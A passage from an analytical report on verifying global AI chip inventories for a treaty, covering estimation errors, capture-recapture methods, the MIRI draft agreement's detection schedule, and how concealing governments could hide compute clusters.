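The ledgers' main benefit is accuracy. Epoch's figure for Microsoft could be wrong by half a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's and the server makers' ledgers should list each delivery. The ledgers would help less with the unlisted owners, many of which bought through distributors. If investigators identified none of those owners, they could assign 81% of chips to an owner, almost the same share as with public data. The share would rise to 95% if they identified all of them and smuggling was at the bottom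 of Epoch's range. Both figures exclude Huawei's chips, about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, because Huawei's records are in China.

The range of 90% to 99% assumes that every owner declares all its working chips but can't prove what happened to the rest. At a loss rate of 1% a year, about 1% of the capacity sold would be unaccounted for, and at 10% a year, about 10%. Good scrap records would improve both figures. Without China's cooperation, inspectors would also be unable to account for about 1.8 million H100-equivalents of official and smuggled chips.

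A full count would have to include chips in server factories, in warehouses and in transit, because 4 million to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were not yet in use at the end of 2025.

It is also too late to count the end-2025 stock directly. Inspectors would have to count today's chips and subtract everything delivered since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments at roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Suppose inspectors find 50 million H100-equivalents, and the ledgers show that 30 million arrived after 2025. If each figure has an independent error of 1%, the typical error in the remaining 20 million is about 0.6 million, or 3%. Inspectors would do better to take the inventory as of the day they start counting and use the older records to check it.

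### When records share an error

Adding up many estimates usually reduces the error, because some are too high and others too low. This works only if the errors have different causes. Epoch AI warns that its intervals for different owners depend partly on the same estimate of Nvidia's total sales. If that total is 10% too high, the figures for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will probably all be too high.

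For *n* owners of equal size, the error in their combined holdings is:

*error of the total = error for one owner × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)*

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. With five owners and an error of 10% for each, the combined error is 4.5% if ρ is 0 and 7.7% if it is 0.5. If ρ is 1, the combined error is still 10%, so splitting the estimate among five owners does not reduce it.

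The estimate for the remaining owners, the least certain group, is calculated by subtracting the other owners' estimates from the total, so any errors in those estimates carry over to it. If the total is right but the estimate for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle is 15% too high, 1.4 million of the H100-equivalents attributed to them belong to the remaining owners, whose estimate would rise from 2.5 million to 3.9 million.

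Records from different stages of production can share errors too. Epoch AI's component model starts from the sales estimates, so it doesn't give an independent count of chips. Epoch AI also cautions that an error early in the calculation carries through to later steps.

This problem would remain even if companies opened their ledgers. Suppose a distributor names a false customer in Malaysia. The server maker copies the name into its ledger, Nvidia copies it from the server maker, and an exporter puts it on a licence application. Investigators would then find four matching records that all came from the distributor's false entry. Before treating a match as confirmation, they need to find out who first entered the information and whether anyone else checked it.

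Records are more useful as checks when the people who wrote them had different motives and didn't copy each other. Epoch AI spotted a probable smuggling route through Malaysia because Chinese and Malaysian customs had recorded very different values for the same trade.

In a newer check, Epoch AI used customs data to estimate where chips ended up. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. In the table of owners, Chinese companies have about 9%, counting official purchases and smuggled chips. The agreement is encouraging, although the 10% measures location and the 9% ownership, and they cover different periods. Both depend on an estimate of China's own production, so a mistake about Huawei could skew them in the same direction.

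### Estimating what two lists miss

Two incomplete lists can sometimes show how much both of them miss. Biologists use the method to estimate fish populations: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For lists with *n₁* and *n₂* entries, of which *m* appear on both, the estimated total is:

*N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

Suppose investigators want to know how many sites in a country have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. Server makers' delivery records lead them to 800 sites, and electricity companies' records lead them to 500, with 400 sites on both lists. The server makers' records therefore include 80% of the sites that the electricity companies found. If they include 80% of all sites, the total is:

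*N = 800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000*

The two lists together contain 900 different sites, so about 100 are missing from both. Chance alone would typically change the estimate of 100 by about 16.

Matching mistakes can matter more than chance. A server maker may list a site under the cloud company's name while the electricity company lists it under the landlord's. If investigators recognize only 320 of the 400 matches, the formula gives a total of 1,250 sites. They would also count 80 sites twice, so they would think they had 980 different sites and were missing 270, when only 100 are missing.

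The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. But large and well-known sites are easier to find in any kind of record, so the lists overlap more than the method assumes and the estimate is too low.

Epoch AI's smuggling data, for example, lists 12 cases of chips diverted outside China and six entries with chip counts for resale inside China. Five cases are on both lists. The formula gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 cases, only one more than the 13 already known. That must be too low, since reporters had found more than 70 distributors of smuggled chips in 2024 alone. The overlap is high because some investigations followed chips from the exporter to the Chinese buyer, which put the same case on both lists.

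The method cannot count sites that someone deliberately kept off both lists, because it only estimates how many sites both lists missed by chance. In the example with 1,000 sites, suppose a government has also built 50 secret ones. It bought the servers through false customers and powers them with its own generator. These sites have no chance of appearing on either list, so *n₁*, *n₂* and *m* stay the same, and the estimate is still 1,000, as it would be with 500 secret sites.

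A third list would help only if the concealment didn't also keep sites off that list. A whistleblower's list of secret sites, for example, might have no overlap with the other two, which would be a clear sign that both had missed the same kind of site.

### How quickly could investigators find the clusters?

The most detailed plan for locating existing chips is in a November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They rate 11 methods for finding clusters of different sizes. To track the supply chain, they propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, startups and server makers, then comparing them with the clusters that owners have declared.

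The table shows their ratings for this method and their schedule. It also shows how long a cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in the draft. The times assume that chips run at about half their rated 8-bit speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration | Supply-chain tracking, domestic | Supply-chain tracking, international |
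|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | Not rated | Not rated |

"Somewhat useful" means governments can't rely on the method. The lower domestic rating for small clusters makes sense, because a few dozen GPUs are easy to resell without leaving a record. The higher international rating is harder to explain, since the draft gives domestic authorities complete sales records and suggests foreign inspectors might check only samples. This may be because foreign inspectors would mainly look for secret government projects, which Scher and colleagues expect to have bought chips through traceable channels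 at some point. The domestic rating seems the safer guide to whether sales records can locate small groups of chips.

For the smallest clusters, Scher and colleagues put more weight on people than on records. Domestic authorities could pay owners to hand over chips or move them to monitored sites, run sting operations, and watch repair shops and the black market. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as very useful only for clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors at every size from 16 H100-equivalents up, because someone inside a secret project may be the only source a foreign government can reach.

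The schedule is an untested judgment. Its deadlines appear to be based on how soon governments would need to find each cluster, since every deadline falls just before the smallest cluster it covers could reach 10²⁴ operations. Larger clusters in the same group could reach that total sooner. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents would need only 1.3 days but would not have to be under monitoring until day 10, enough time for seven such training runs.

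Scher and colleagues expect that before the agreement takes effect on Day 1, governments will have been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and large data centers will have had time to install security equipment. If governments began with only public data, the first two deadlines would be very hard to meet.

Scher and colleagues also expect the early deadlines to cover most chips, even though most clusters would take longer to register. Their estimate relies on a curve fitted to a dataset of AI supercomputers, and such data is probably best for large machines and worst for clusters of 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents. If there are more small clusters than the curve predicts, more of the world's chips would remain unregistered until day 100 or later.

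Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach similar conclusions about where to start. They propose locating chips at one point in time, through owners' reports, inspections or monitoring of chip factories, and then keeping track of them with cameras or location checks. Inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, while remote checks probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

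They recommend tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and secret sites may be hard to detect. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across many locations. A government that broke a treaty might then split training among several sites of, say, 5,000 chips, each small enough to attract little attention. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

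As a deliberate worst case, *Verification for International AI Governance* assumes that developers can spread training across many data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms will improve quickly. Both assumptions make a small gap in the inventory more serious. If better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model by a factor of ten, a missed cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could do work that now takes 10,000.

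The other two assumptions are that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover that work. Inspectors would then need access to some of the buildings that governments most want to keep closed. On these assumptions, the group concludes that states couldn't yet verify rules about data center computing but probably could after five years of serious effort. That judgment is about checking what chips are doing, which is harder than counting them. A list of chips can be ready earlier, but states would still need monitoring equipment before they could enforce rules on training.

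### The largest cluster that could be missed

The share of chips an inventory accounts for gives only an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster:

*largest possible missed cluster = total stock × (1 − share accounted for)*

With a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, an inventory that is 99% complete could miss 200,000 of them. If the missing chips were all in one cluster, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 84 minutes, which would be an urgent problem for a treaty. If they were scattered among 12,500 unrelated owners with 16 H100-equivalents each, the problem would not be urgent, because no single owner could perform that many operations in less than two years.

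The inventory would have to be 99.995% complete for its total alone to rule out a missed cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents. The US plutonium account was off by about 2.5%. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but an error of only 0.005% still isn't a realistic target.

Other evidence can tighten the limit. Satellites would have a good chance of finding a hidden cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents in one building. For clusters below about 10,000, inspectors would depend much more on ledgers and informants. A 97% complete inventory backed by thorough satellite and power checks could therefore be safer than a 99% complete one without them.

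Investigators can also sort the missing chips by buyer. Suppose small businesses bought 150,000 of the missing chips, none more than 400, and two distributors bought the other 50,000. Investigators should start with the distributors, because those chips could easily have gone to one customer. They should also check whether any of the small businesses share an owner.

If training across many sites works well, the size of each building matters less than who controls the chips. Forty hidden sites of 5,000 H100-equivalents could work together as a cluster of 200,000, although the connections between them might reveal them. A treaty would therefore need limits on both the total missing computing power that one government or company could control and the size of the largest missed site.

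The same percentage error could also hide more chips in a country that has more of them. If the United States had 72% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and China had 10%, a 1% error would be about 144,000 H100-equivalents in the American account and 20,000 in the Chinese one. If the two countries agreed to the same percentage limit, the United States would have room to hide a cluster about seven times as large as China could. Giving both the same limit in H100-equivalents would be fairer, but the United States would have to keep much more accurate records to meet it.

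### Cooperative and concealing states

Suppose ledgers show that a country received 1 million H100-equivalents, and chip owners there declare 970,000. In a cooperative country, the missing 30,000 are probably broken boards, late deliveries, spares and chips at companies that kept poor records. Investigators can ask for serial numbers, visit the warehouses and interview staff, which should shrink the gap.

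A government that is hiding chips could have all 30,000 missing ones in one building. It will falsify the records that inspectors are least able to check. The missing share is still 3%, but the errors are all meant to hide chips, so inspectors can't expect them to cancel out or be spread evenly.

The Oxford-led group distinguishes cooperative verification, in which a state helps prove its compliance, from unilateral verification, in which others use satellites and intelligence without its help. For a chip inventory, foreign suppliers' records fall between the two. A government that refuses to admit inspectors still can't erase TSMC's record of the dies that went into its chips. Others can use such records to set an upper limit on how many foreign-made chips it could have, even if its own declaration is false.

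This limit is weakest for China. At the end of 2025, given the smuggled chips and the disagreement about Huawei's output, China could have had 0.7 million to 2 million H100-equivalents that foreign records could not assign to an owner. Those chips were probably divided among many buyers, but foreign records alone could not rule out that the Chinese government controlled a cluster as large as xAI's two main sites combined, about 0.55 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images make a single site of that size very unlikely, but they would be much less useful for detecting a hundred sites of 5,500 each.
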